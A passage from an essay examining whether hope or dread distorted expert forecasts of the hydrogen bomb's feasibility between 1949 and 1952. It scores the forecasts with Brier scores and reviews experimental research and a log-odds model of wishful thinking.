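A book published in 1954 claimed that Oppenheimer expected that experiment to fail. Bethe, who attended the GAC's October 1950 meeting at Los Alamos as a guest, denied this. As far as he could tell, Oppenheimer and the rest of the committee expected it to succeed but thought it irrelevant because it would not address the main difficulty. The experiment succeeded in May 1951. Lawrence had bet a worried Teller five dollars that it would, and Teller was delighted to pay. The critics had forecast success, while the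 bomb's greatest enthusiast had bet on failure. The bet is only weak evidence of what Teller expected, because the stake was small and people sometimes bet against what they want so as to have some consolation if they don't get it.

### The forecast that failed

By the GAC's meeting in September 1950, three of its members had left and three new ones had joined, including Willard Libby, a chemist who had supported the Super the year before. Most of the committee now doubted that the Super would work soon, or at all. When they met again at the end of October, Teller argued that some uncertainties in the new calculations might turn out in the bomb's favour. Fermi replied that better data would probably only confirm the calculations' bleak result.

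Teller had no other plan. Bethe describes him as desperate between October 1950 and January 1951, trying to save the classical Super with one complicated scheme after another, none of which showed much promise. He still asked to have the laboratory largely at his disposal for another year or more.

That winter a panel of ten under Oppenheimer reported on the long-range aims of the atomic weapons programme. It cited the recent calculations and concluded that the hydrogen bomb was at best a long-range project, unlikely to be ready in the next five years. The panel recommended that Los Alamos concentrate on better atomic bombs.

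Strauss, who had left the AEC by then, was furious. In a draft memorandum for Truman, he complained that men who had once opposed the Super on moral grounds were now seizing on scientific objections. He compared relying on them to putting a commander who did not want to fight in charge of a campaign. He told Dean that Oppenheimer was sabotaging the programme.

Strauss was right that the panel's conclusion suited its chairman. But the panel also included Alvarez and three generals who usually supported the hydrogen bomb, and they signed it too. Alvarez later said that Oppenheimer had duped him and that he had not understood the report. That may be true, but he said it while testifying against Oppenheimer at the 1954 hearing. The panel relied on sound calculations, and the design they discredited was never revived.

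The panel mistakenly turned a judgement about one design into a forecast for the whole programme. Five years was a long time for a laboratory full of able people to look for another design. In October 1949 the GAC had kept the two questions separate, giving an attack on the problem better than even odds of success without backing any particular design. A panel under a keener chairman might have done the same, or perhaps any group would have made this mistake when the only known approach had failed and Teller himself could not suggest a convincing replacement.

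### The new idea

On 9 March 1951 Teller and Ulam issued a secret report containing half of a new approach to the hydrogen bomb. Ulam had come to his part while studying a different problem. Teller supplied the other half within a month. Bethe thought Teller's despair had driven him to an invention he might not have made in calmer conditions.

Opinion changed very quickly. By the end of May, the associate director of Los Alamos had sent Bethe a plan for the laboratory's future work that put the new idea first. When Bethe visited in early June, everyone in the Theoretical Division was talking about it. Oppenheimer chaired a meeting at Princeton in mid-June to review the programme. Teller was not on the list of speakers but insisted on being heard. According to Teller, Oppenheimer "warmly supported this new approach".

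The sceptics therefore gave up their forecast within about three months of seeing good evidence against it. That October the GAC, still under Oppenheimer, called the new approach "certainly interesting, possibly encouraging", and thought it could well lead to a test within a year. The test came less than thirteen months later. The sceptics' change of mind is hard to reconcile with Strauss's portrayal of them as men who would use any technical argument they could find to stop the bomb.

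Their views on whether to build the bomb changed too. Bethe testified that once thermonuclear weapons seemed very likely to be possible, he felt the United States should have them first and as soon as possible. Oppenheimer told the same hearing that if the new design had been available in 1949, the GAC would never have opposed the project. That fits badly with the majority annex he signed at the time, which rested on "the extreme dangers to mankind" and said that a super bomb should never be produced. By 1954 he was defending himself against charges that he had obstructed the programme, and had good reason to remember his objections as technical. But if he and Bethe were even partly right about themselves, their estimates of feasibility helped shape their attitudes, and an expert who opposes a weapon and doubts it will work may have had the doubt first.

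Some people who had doubted that a hydrogen bomb could be built still opposed it after their doubts ended. In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer and Bush tried to prevent the first full test, but found no support in Washington. Its members argued that nobody could develop a hydrogen bomb without testing, so a test ban might still prevent anyone from acquiring one.

Meanwhile, Teller had become the pessimist. In September 1951 the laboratory urged him to lead the theoretical work on the test device. He wanted an earlier test date, thought the people were not up to the job, and left. Bethe, who was no longer his friend when he wrote about it, says Teller was convinced that nothing would go right unless the laboratory was organised quite differently.

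### The test of 1 November 1952

The device went off on schedule and was a complete success, but it was the size of a house. The United States did not test a hydrogen bomb that a plane could carry until March 1954. That bomb exploded with nearly twice the predicted force. The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, after an intermediate device in 1953. The table gives the main forecasts and what happened.

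| Date | Forecaster | Attitude to the weapon at the time | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 1949 | Teller, Ulam, Gamow and Manley | Teller strongly in favour; Ulam without moral objections | "Good chance", given enough of a scarce material | The design they had in mind failed; another worked in 1952 |
| 21 October 1949 | Oppenheimer | Uneasy, but against opposing its exploration | Not sure it will work | Too vague to check |
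| 30 October 1949 | GAC, main report | All hoped to avoid it | Better than even chance within five years, given a concerted effort | Device in three years; bomb a plane could carry in under four and a half |
| 30 October 1949 | GAC, majority annex | Wanted it never produced | "By no means certain" that anyone can develop it, or that the Russians will within a decade | Both countries did, the Soviet Union in about six years |
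| 9 November 1949 | AEC commissioners | Three against, two conditionally in favour | Better than even chance; probably at least three years | Device eight days short of three years |
| 25 November 1949 | Strauss | Strongly in favour | Better than 50-50; perhaps two years | Device in just over two years and eleven months |
| September 1950 | GAC | Mixed, after a change of members | Most doubt it will work soon, or at all | The classical Super was abandoned; another design worked in just over two years |
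| Winter 1950–51 | Oppenheimer's panel | Chairman opposed; several members in favour | Unlikely within five years | Device in under two years |
| October 1951 | GAC | Supported work on the new design | Could well lead to a test within a year | Test in just under thirteen months |

Whether some of these forecasts came true depends on what counts as the weapon. The commissioners said it would take at least three years. That was wrong by eight days if the house-sized device counts, but right by more than a year if the weapon had to fit in a plane. The definition doesn't affect the two five-year forecasts. The GAC thought a weapon was likely within five years and the Oppenheimer panel thought it unlikely, and in both cases it arrived in that time.

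## How to tell whether hope changed an estimate

Most of the advisers who opposed the Super in 1949 still gave it better than even odds. That suggests their hopes had not changed their forecasts much, but a single comparison can mislead. Four checks together give a better answer, and they work for any past estimate with a reasonable paper trail:

1. Compare people who had the same information but wanted opposite answers. If hope matters, their estimates should differ in the direction of their wishes.
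2. See what made the estimates move. New evidence should move them, and a change in what people want should not.
3. Compare what people wrote privately with what they told officials, and their technical writing with their advocacy.
4. Score the forecasts against what happened.

Only comparing an expert's private and official statements can distinguish strategic misreporting from wishful thinking. An expert who misreports may give their real estimate in a diary or a letter to a friend, whereas a wishful thinker gives everyone the same estimate.

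### Choosing the records

The checks need records of what people thought before they knew the answer. The best are letters, diaries and reports from 1949 and 1950, because nobody could tailor them to a result that hadn't happened yet. Much of the familiar story comes from the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance. By then everyone knew that the bomb worked, and Oppenheimer's career depended on who had said what about it. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the board voted two to one to revoke his clearance, and the laboratory's scientists later shunned Teller for testifying against him. Galison and Bernstein warn that historians who rely too heavily on the transcript have made the dispute look like a fight between two fixed camps.

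Memories also change. Alvarez testified in 1954 that Oppenheimer had seemed lukewarm about the Super before the end of October 1949, but in 1988 Alvarez told Galison that he had expected Oppenheimer to be a strong supporter.

Even simple facts are in dispute. In Galison and Bernstein's account of the June 1951 Princeton meeting, which draws partly on the 1954 transcript, Teller had to insist on being heard. Bethe, who was there, called the same story incorrect when he found it in a biography of Oppenheimer. He recalled that the whole purpose of the meeting was to discuss Teller's new idea, and that Teller gave the main presentation and lost patience only afterwards, when Los Alamos leaders presented plans he thought too slow. The two versions give very different impressions of how Oppenheimer received an idea he might not have wanted to succeed.

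Late sources are still worth using, especially when a statement goes against the speaker's interests. Bethe's admission that he had hoped to prove the bomb impossible is useful to anyone who wants to accuse the sceptics of bias, so he had little reason to invent it.

People also tend to judge a forecast by whether they like the policy that went with it. In 1975 the summary of Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* described the General Advisory Committee's opposition to building the weapon as "basically correct". The committee could have been right about the policy and badly wrong about the odds, or the reverse.

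### Opposite wishes, similar odds

The General Advisory Committee (GAC) opposed an all-out effort and Strauss wanted one, yet in late 1949 both gave better than even odds of success. Strauss may have repeated the committee's figure. The Atomic Energy Commission had probably already done so when it listed those odds among the premises that all five commissioners accepted as "technical and demonstrable". There may have been only one independent estimate, though it came from opponents of the bomb.

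One advocate did think the committee's figure was too low. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to Truman on 21 November that success seemed "highly probable" and that intensive work might produce a bomb in early 1952. He suspected that opponents who spoke of five years and roughly even odds were trying "to dampen feelings of urgency".

McMahon wanted the bomb and gave it higher odds than the GAC did, as one would expect if wishes mattered. But he and the committee also differed in what they knew. McMahon was a politician passing on what he had heard at Los Alamos and elsewhere, and he argued mainly that physicists had studied the Super since 1942 and found no reason to expect failure. The GAC knew that this was not very reassuring, because there were still "very great uncertainties" in the theory and nobody had done the calculations that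 might have revealed problems.

Not every advocate shared his confidence. Two days after McMahon's letter, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in *The United States Military Position* (1949) that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, but they treated its feasibility as a question the country still had to answer.

The autumn of 1950 is a cleaner comparison because by then Teller and Fermi had the same calculations. Teller expected the remaining uncertainties to turn out in the bomb's favour, and Fermi expected better data to confirm the bad news. This time the estimates did divide according to people's wishes. But Fermi had been just as cautious in 1947, when he supported the work, and Ulam, who had no moral objection to the bomb, had produced much of the bad news himself. Teller and von Neumann, who disagreed with the general view in 1950, both wanted the bomb.

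### What moved the estimates

If hope drove the estimates, they should have changed whenever people's feelings changed. Feelings about the Super shifted sharply after Hiroshima, after the first Soviet atomic test and after the Korean War began. The important technical news, the calculations of 1950 and the new design of spring 1951, came at other times.

The opponents' estimates mostly followed the technical findings. The Scientific Panel turned against the Super in 1945 while still calling its prospects favourable, and the GAC did much the same in 1949. Serious doubts spread through the committee only after Ulam and Fermi's calculations, and the doubters dropped their doubts within about three months of the new design.

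The advocates' dates changed more with politics. McMahon pointed out that the AEC's programme of a year earlier had envisaged a Super by about 1958. After the Soviet test he thought early 1952 possible, and Strauss suggested about two years. Some of this change was reasonable, since a larger effort should take less time. But neither man explained how much time the extra effort would save, so we cannot tell how much of the change came from alarm.

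An estimate can also move in the right direction by the wrong amount. In the winter of 1950–51 Oppenheimer's panel thought a hydrogen bomb unlikely within five years. Suppose that "better than even" in 1949 meant 0.6 and that "unlikely" meant 0.2. Whether that was too large a fall depends on how much of the original 0.6 rested on the classical Super. Call the chance that the classical Super would work *c*. Once it has failed, the chance of success by some other route is

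(0.6 − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

If *c* was 0.5, this comes to 0.2, which matches the panel's figure. If *c* was 0.3, it comes to 0.43, and the panel was much too pessimistic. The same fall could therefore be a correct response to the evidence or a large overreaction. Nobody can work out which it was, because the GAC gave no figure for the classical Super alone. The comparison is also rough because the two groups had different members and assumed different levels of effort.

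### Private words and official advice

Few public statements about feasibility exist to compare with private ones. In November 1949, after a senator accidentally mentioned the Super on television, Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing it publicly. The useful comparison is between what the advisers told officials in secret and what they told each other.

Galison and Bernstein quote Lilienthal's diary for the Saturday of the GAC meeting. Conant was flatly against the bomb on moral grounds, and Hartley Rowe, an engineer on the committee, said, "We built one Frankenstein." They and their colleagues argued about whether there are grades of morality and whether the country would accept a refusal. Nobody in the passage claims the bomb would not work. At lunch that day, by Alvarez's account, Oppenheimer told him and Serber that the United States should not build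 the bomb because the Soviets would then build one too, but would not if America held back. If Oppenheimer had privately thought the bomb impossible, he could easily have said so then, since both his companions were physicists and Serber already doubted the design.

The opponents gave much the same reasons in private as in their signed advice. The exception is the majority annex to the GAC's report, in which six members described the odds less favourably than in the main text they had agreed to the same weekend. This change is the best evidence that any of them let a policy argument influence a technical judgement, though they changed the emphasis without giving a lower number.

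Enthusiasts for the bomb also began to sound more confident. In October, even Teller acknowledged in his letter to colleagues that the Super might not be feasible. A month later, McMahon told the President that success was highly probable.

Private letters also need some caution, because their writers may be trying to persuade. Glenn Seaborg, a chemist and the one GAC member who missed the October meeting, wrote to Oppenheimer beforehand that he deplored the prospect of a tremendous effort on the Super, but could not conclude that the country should not make one. In 1976 he explained that he had used conciliatory wording because he thought nothing else would persuade Oppenheimer. He was writing about policy, but a physicist could slant a remark about feasibility for the same reason.

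### Scoring the forecasts

Scoring these forecasts requires converting their words into numbers. The table counts "better than even" as 0.6, "good chance" as 0.7, "highly probable" as 0.85 and "unlikely" as 0.2. It gives each forecast two Brier scores, one as an estimate of feasibility by any route, where the outcome was success, and one as an estimate for the classical Super alone, where the outcome was failure.

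| Forecast | Number assumed | Score for any route | Score for the classical Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teller, Ulam, Gamow and Manley, October 1949 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| General Advisory Committee, October 1949 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| McMahon, November 1949 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Strauss, November 1949 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Oppenheimer's panel, winter 1950–51 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The ranking reverses from one column to the other. McMahon has the best score for any route and the worst for the classical Super, and the panel's positions are the opposite. Someone could therefore make either the sceptics or the enthusiasts look foolish by choosing which column to cite.

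It is fairest to score each forecaster on the question they were answering. The GAC was estimating success by any route, so it should get 0.16. Teller and the other three had the classical Super in mind in October 1949, so 0.49 is the fairer score for them. The panel's evidence was about the classical Super, but its forecast was for the whole programme, so it should get 0.64. Even if "unlikely" is read more generously, as a probability of 0.3, the panel still scores badly, at 0.49.

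Deadlines affect the scores nearly as much. The table leaves out the dates Strauss and McMahon gave, because both men hedged them. If Strauss meant a probability of 0.6 within two years, his score rises to 0.36, since the November 1952 test came almost a year too late. If McMahon meant 0.85 by the end of March 1952, his score rises from 0.02 to 0.72. The GAC and the panel each gave a five-year period that included the test, so their scores stay the same.

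All five forecasts concern one event, so different luck would have changed every score. If nobody had thought of the new design until 1960, the GAC would have scored 0.36 and the panel 0.04, even though the forecasters' reasoning in 1949 and 1950 would have been the same. The outcome for the classical Super is also slightly uncertain, because the laboratory abandoned it based on calculations and never tested a complete bomb of that kind.

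### Strauss's charge

Strauss thought that men who had failed to stop the Super on moral grounds were now using technical objections instead. If he was right, their technical estimates should have been low in October 1949, when they most needed arguments against the bomb, and they should have kept their doubts after the new design appeared. Neither happened. They did become pessimistic after Truman overruled them, as Strauss noticed, but that was also when Ulam did his calculations.

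According to Time's *The Atom*, the board that judged Oppenheimer in 1954 found that in the autumn of 1949 he was willing to give an all-out effort better than even odds of success, and that he strongly opposed the weapon on moral and political grounds. The board held his conduct against him, but it did not find that he had disguised a moral objection as a technical one. By its account, he had stated both his odds and his objection openly.

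The board also noted that Oppenheimer knew the existing effort was meagre and that, at that pace, success was unlikely for many years. So in 1949 he could honestly have given an official a high figure or a low one, depending on how much effort he assumed. An adviser who wants to discourage a project can quote the low figure and leave out the assumption, but the GAC quoted the high figure and stated what it assumed.

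A weaker version of Strauss's charge is harder to dismiss. Oppenheimer seemed pleased with the bad news, and a chairman who is pleased with bad news may not ask very hard what else might work. But the bomb's supporters on his panel had good reason to ask, and they also signed.

### Could anyone have foreseen the new design?

Bethe defended the sceptics by arguing that nobody could have predicted the new design. *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) compares this argument with Teller's view, using two assessments from 1952 that stayed secret for about forty years. Bethe wrote in May that the discovery was "largely accidental". In August, Teller replied that it was "a relatively slight modification" of ideas generally known in 1946.

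Each man's account of the invention supported the policy he favoured. If the idea was an accident, the Russians had probably not had it, and the United States could safely avoid provoking them with a larger public effort. If it was a small step from what Fuchs had heard at Los Alamos in 1946, the Russians might be well ahead. Teller's version made his own invention look less impressive, which normally counts in a witness's favour. But he also told the 1954 hearing that the country could have had the bomb in 1947 if Los Alamos had kept its best people on the problem, which made his opponents look responsible for years of delay. Bethe denied that any years had been lost, arguing that until about 1950 the laboratory lacked the staff, computers and experience with atomic bombs that it needed.

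Gorelik reports that the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov made the same discovery three years after Teller, without having seen the intelligence reports from Fuchs. An idea that two people reach separately looks less like a miracle. But the Americans had tested their device by then, and it is much easier to look for a solution when you know that one exists.

Gorelik also points out that in both countries the successful design came only after scientists had given up on the old one. In 1950 the Americans found that the classical Super was a dead end, and in 1951 they had a replacement. The Soviets gave up on their version of the same design at the end of 1953, and Sakharov's idea followed. Two cases are not many, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. When a favoured design fails, able people are free to look elsewhere, so the failure lowers the overall chance of success by less than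 it first appears to.

A forecaster in 1950 could also consider that Teller, by Bethe's count, had already invented two other approaches, in 1946 and 1947. Neither offered a practical way to build a full-scale weapon at the time, but they showed that new ideas did emerge, even if nobody could have predicted what the next one would be.

### Did Teller's wishes do more harm?

Bethe thought the greater mistake was on the other side. He wrote that the calculations of 1950 had shown that the GAC's technical scepticism was far more justified than the committee had dreamed. The checks give him some support. Teller's expectations changed least when the bad news came, and the "good chance" that he and three colleagues gave the classical Super scored poorly.

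But Teller could be critical of his own ideas. Bethe records that in September 1947 Teller wrote a "most pessimistic report" on one of the alternative approaches he had invented the year before. This suggests that he did not believe in every idea that might lead to a hydrogen bomb. He seems to have been most attached to the classical Super, on which he had spent the most time.

Teller's wishes also helped produce the bomb. In the 1952 assessment that Gorelik quotes, Bethe wrote that Teller was the only American scientist who could have made the discovery, and gave his "persistent belief in thermonuclear reactions" as one of the reasons. At the 1954 hearing, Bethe said that a successful project needs a mind like Teller's to invent things and another kind to weed out the bad ideas. For a forecaster, an enthusiast's opinion of his own design deserves a discount, but the work of a gifted and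 stubborn enthusiast raises the chance that somebody will find a design that succeeds.

On balance, the evidence that enthusiasm distorted estimates of the Super is stronger than the evidence that dread did. Enthusiasm also did more harm, since Los Alamos put much of a year's work into an experiment that could not settle the main difficulty. The panel's pessimistic forecast had little time to do harm, because the new design appeared within months. This judgment depends heavily on Bethe, who had taken a side.

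### The first Soviet atomic bomb

American forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb are a useful comparison. Bethe recalled that in 1945 Vannevar Bush and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime atomic project, predicted that the Russians would need fifteen or twenty years. Most scientists disagreed. Bethe and the physicist Frederick Seitz argued in print that a determined nation would need about five years, and the Soviet Union took four.

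What people wanted doesn't fully explain why their forecasts differed. Scientists who favoured international control had a reason to say that the American monopoly would be short, and Groves, who had guarded its secrets, had a reason to think it would last. But Bush also wanted international control, and by Bethe's account he forecast a long monopoly. Groves and the scientists also knew different things, because he had spent the war dealing with the industrial difficulties and they had dealt with the physics. The scientists were partly lucky, too. Bethe acknowledged that none of them knew about Fuchs, whose spying certainly helped the Russians.

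By 1949 the official forecasts had become much more accurate. Manley told his colleagues at Los Alamos that October that the laboratory had assumed the Russians would not have a bomb until 1952. He concluded that the Americans knew so little about Soviet work that they should stop assuming any timetable. McMahon instead erred in the opposite direction. After complaining that intelligence agencies had missed the first Soviet test by three years, he warned Truman that Stalin might have a Super within three years, two years or even less. The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb six years later.

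McMahon also pointed out that some opponents of the Super had insisted since 1945 that Russia would soon build an atomic bomb, but were now suggesting that a Russian Super might be a decade away. Each forecast supported the policy they favored at the time, first international control and then restraint. Their hopes seem to have influenced their estimates, and the long forecast was wrong. Physicists knew in 1945 how to make an atomic bomb, while nobody knew in 1949 how to make a Super, which could explain the longer forecast without wishful thinking. But the three AEC commissioners who opposed the Super had the same information, and they agreed with Strauss and Dean that the Russians could probably build one about as fast as the Americans.

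Wishes can also affect how people score an estimate against the outcome. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested an intermediate device. Bethe, who chaired the committee that analysed the results, wrote that it was not a true hydrogen bomb. Strauss insisted that it was, and Bethe thought Strauss wanted to justify his own claim that the American programme had been necessary and urgent.

### The German physicists at Farm Hall

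From July 1945 to January 1946 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. The ten included Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German uranium project, and Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission. The British government released the transcripts in 1992. They are unusually good evidence of private opinion because the men did not believe anyone was listening, and Heisenberg laughed when a colleague wondered about microphones.

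On 6 August they heard that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. Pride may have played a part, since he had thought the Germans were ahead, but his own work had also led him to expect enormous difficulties. He accepted the news that evening, after a fuller broadcast. Little more than a week later he gave his colleagues a far better explanation of the bomb than he had given on the first night. He revised his estimate quickly once he had evidence, whatever he wanted to be true.

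The leaders of the German atomic project had earlier made the same mistake as Oppenheimer's panel. By 1942 they had concluded that an atomic bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war. They were right about Germany but wrongly assumed that the same was true of everyone else, who had more money and were trying other methods.

On the night of the news, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of the younger physicists, suggested that they had failed because they had not really wanted to succeed. Hahn said he did not believe it. Max von Laue, another of the ten, wrote years later that his colleagues had developed this version of events in their conversations at Farm Hall. Weizsäcker was speaking in private, but he already knew how the race had ended, and his listeners had good reasons to want his explanation to be true. A letter he wrote in 1942 would be better evidence of what he had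 hoped for then.

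## How large the bias is in experiments and among working experts

Nobody can rerun October 1949 with a Fermi who wanted the hydrogen bomb, but psychologists and economists can run a similar test on a small scale. They give people the same evidence, assign them opposite wishes at random and compare their forecasts. Any systematic difference must somehow come from the wishes. For years these experiments showed surprisingly little wishful thinking. The clearest evidence of it came when researchers studied people who were afraid of something.

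### Experiments with little or no effect

*The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1995) reported a series of experiments that mostly failed to find any bias. In four of them, people looked at a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and estimated the probability of drawing one colour at random. They gave no higher probabilities when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In two others, people read stories about contests, such as a custody fight between parents. Details that made readers want one side to win did not make them think it more likely to win. A slight effect appeared only when readers would get a prize if a particular contestant won.

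The last experiment was closer to real forecasting. Participants estimated the chance that the Dow Jones share index would move by more than 20 points in a week. Some would win a prize if it did and others if it did not, and everyone could earn money for accuracy. Their wishes made no difference to their estimates. The stock market leaves far more room for self-deception than a jar of beads does, so a lack of ambiguity cannot explain all of these results.

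Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that desire affects which evidence comes to mind, but not the probability people give once they have a fixed body of evidence. This is only partly reassuring for someone setting up a panel on a new technology, because the experts won't be given all the evidence. They have to decide which objections to work through and which calculations to check, and their wishes can influence those decisions.

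*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed the field. Its statistical analysis covered experiments in which researchers varied the desirability of an outcome that participants could not affect. According to Engelmann and colleagues' summary, people tended to predict the outcome they wanted but did not give it a higher probability or express more confidence in it.

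These findings are compatible, because someone who thinks two teams are equally likely to win, and has to name one, may as well name her favourite while still putting its chances at 50 per cent. In *The desirability bias in predictions* (2010), Windschitl, Smith and colleagues report five experiments that supported this explanation, which they call biased guessing. An adviser who has to answer yes or no may therefore show a bias that would not appear in her probability estimate.

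### Farmers and bakers

Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, found a clearer effect among 145 Oxford students. Each student looked at twelve charts of past wheat prices, adapted from real share prices, and predicted the price on a later day. In half the sessions the students were "farmers", who earned more if the price turned out high, and in the other half they were "bakers", who earned more if it turned out low. Everyone could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

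The farmers' predictions were on average £452 higher than the other group's, on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. If both groups erred by the same amount in opposite directions, each was off by about £226, or 2 per cent of the range. These figures exclude thirteen students who admitted that they had not always given their best guess. Including them reduces the gap to £390, probably because some were hedging. A farmer could hedge by predicting a low price, so that the accuracy bonus would make up for some of the lost income if the wheat sold badly.

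The gap was much larger on ambiguous charts, at £635 on the six where students felt least sure and £269 on the other six. Paying more for accuracy did not reduce the gap. It was £298 when the maximum bonus was £1, £569 when it was £2 and £645 when it was £5, though the increase may be due to chance. Students who were generally confident in their predictions had a gap of £628, against £276 for the less confident. That difference is statistically weak, but it gives no support to the idea that confident experts are less biased.

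Pride is an unlikely explanation, since the price of wheat does not reflect on the student predicting it. Selective attention is harder to rule out, because a farmer may dwell on the parts of the chart where the price rose. Bar-Hillel and Budescu thought desire affects predictions in this way.

Other researchers then got the opposite result. Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022), in *Farmers and Bakers*, ran a modified version online with 181 people, and the bakers' predictions were $427 higher than the farmers'. Their main regression lists standard errors of zero, so something probably went wrong in the estimation, but the simple averages also go against wishful thinking. Hedging may explain this, since among the farmers, only those comfortable with risk made inflated predictions. Either way, the £452 is an unreliable guide to how much bias to expect.

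### Fear of a shock or a loss

Most earlier experiments offered people something to gain, but Engelmann and colleagues threatened participants with a shock or a loss, which is closer to dreading a weapon. In each trial, participants had to say which of two patterns they saw, and one of the patterns could bring the shock or loss whatever they answered. The table shows how much less often they were right when that pattern appeared.

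| Experiment | People | Task | Feared outcome | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Which way a briefly flashed pattern tilts | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Same | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Which way a series of eight patterns mostly tilts | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 600 | As in experiment 2 | Losing £0.50, or failing to gain it | About 14 for losses, about −5 for gains |

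In the first four experiments, participants correctly identified 78.1 per cent of the harmless patterns and 69.8 per cent of the feared ones, a gap of 8.3 points. This gap is about twice the size of the bias, because wanting to see the harmless pattern raises accuracy on harmless patterns and lowers it on feared ones. Participants gave the feared answer roughly 4 percentage points less often than unbiased people would have.

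With electric shocks, the gap was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 for the hardest. The other three experiments also had larger gaps on harder patterns. The size of the threat mattered much less. Participants reported more anxiety about losing £5 than about losing 10p, but the gap widened by only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance.

In the second experiment, raising the bonus for accuracy from £0.10 to £8 had little effect on the gap, which stayed at about 17 points. The larger bonus did make participants take longer and report concentrating harder, but the pattern flashed for only a fraction of a second, so they could not see more of it by trying harder.

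The dot task was different, because participants had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Among the 38 per cent who said they sometimes counted, a higher bonus reduced the bias. The 9 per cent who always counted were right 88 per cent of the time and showed no statistically significant bias. This group had only 36 people, and because they chose to count, they may have been unusual in other ways. Still, the most likely explanation is that a higher bonus reduces wishful thinking when it leads people to gather better evidence.

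These experiments give stronger evidence than any of the other studies that desire causes the bias. Participants who clearly understood that their answers did not control the shocks or losses showed almost the same bias as the rest, so a mistaken belief in control probably doesn't explain it. Carelessness caused by fear probably doesn't either, because it should have made people under threat do worse overall than people under no threat, and they did only slightly worse in one experiment and no worse in another. It is also hard to collect one-sided evidence from a single flash lasting 150 milliseconds, which counts against Bar-Hillel and Budescu's view that desire has no effect once the evidence is fixed.

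In the first experiment, participants also stated how confident they were, and fear distorted their stated confidence about as much as it distorted their answers, so biased guessing cannot fully explain the effect. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that earlier laboratory studies found so little bias because nearly all were about gains.

They repeated the shock experiment with fifty new people and found the bias again. Independent checks of recent work in this field are rare and partial. *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"* (Borghi and Shankar, 2025) re-examined five experiments by Melnikoff and Strohminger (2024). They had argued that surprises in how people feel push their beliefs towards what they want. The first three results held up when Borghi and Shankar put back participants excluded for inattention. The data for the fourth experiment were missing, and the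 fifth was only partly reproducible.

### A model in which desire shifts the odds

In *Priors and Desires*, Mayraz (2008) proposed a simple mathematical model of wishful thinking that uses log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a probability of 0.6 means odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

Let *p* be the probability that the evidence supports and *π* the probability that the person ends up believing. Let *b* be how good things will be for her if the weapon works, and *a* how good they will be if it fails. Then

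ln[*π*/(1 − *π*)] = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + *ψ*(*b* − *a*).

The Greek letter *ψ* (psi) stands for how strongly her wishes affect her beliefs. If it is zero, she believes what the evidence supports. If it is positive, she leans towards what she wants, and if it is negative, towards what she fears.

Suppose a physicist dreads a weapon whose true probability of working is 0.6. If *b* − *a* is −2, because she would be much worse off if the weapon worked, and *ψ* is 0.5, desire shifts her log odds by −1.

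1. The evidence gives log odds of ln(1.5) = 0.41.
2. Her dread takes off 1, leaving −0.59.
3. Turning that back into odds gives e^−0.59 = 0.55.
4. The probability is 0.55/(1 + 0.55), or about 0.36.

She now thinks the weapon will probably fail. The same shift does much less harm when the evidence is clear.

| Probability the evidence supports | Probability she believes | Difference (percentage points) |
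|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 23 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 24 |
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 2 |

A shift of −1 has its greatest effect at a probability of about 0.62. If the General Advisory Committee's "better than even" meant something like 0.6, its estimate for the Super was very close to the probability at which wishful thinking could distort it most.

In this model, desire acts like an extra piece of evidence. A shift of −1 has the same effect as seeing a result that is 2.7 times more likely if the weapon will fail than if it will work. Our physicist still learns from real evidence. If she then sees a calculation that is 20 times more likely if the weapon will work than if it will fail, she goes from 0.36 to 0.92, while a neutral colleague would go from 0.6 to 0.97. The gap between them shrinks from 24 points to 5, even though her dread has not changed.

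This weakens one argument in defence of the hydrogen bomb's opponents, which is that they dropped their doubts soon after the new design appeared. People with a sincere bias would also have changed their minds quickly.

When a person's uncertainty about a quantity such as a price or a date follows a bell curve, the model predicts that desire moves the centre of the curve by *ψ* times the stake times the variance, where the stake is how much each extra unit is worth to her. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the bias. If her wish moves her forecast by six months when her standard deviation is two years, it would move it by two years when her standard deviation is four years. Among Mayraz's students, the bias did grow roughly in line with the variance from chart to chart.

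In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) offer a rival model in which people weigh the pleasure of a hopeful belief against the harm from the bad decisions it leads to. If this model were right, a bonus for accuracy five times as large should have cut the bias of Mayraz's students to a fifth. The bias did not fall at all, and his data rule out the predicted drop. Larger bonuses also failed to reduce bias in Engelmann and colleagues' experiment with flashed patterns, which is further evidence against such a trade-off.

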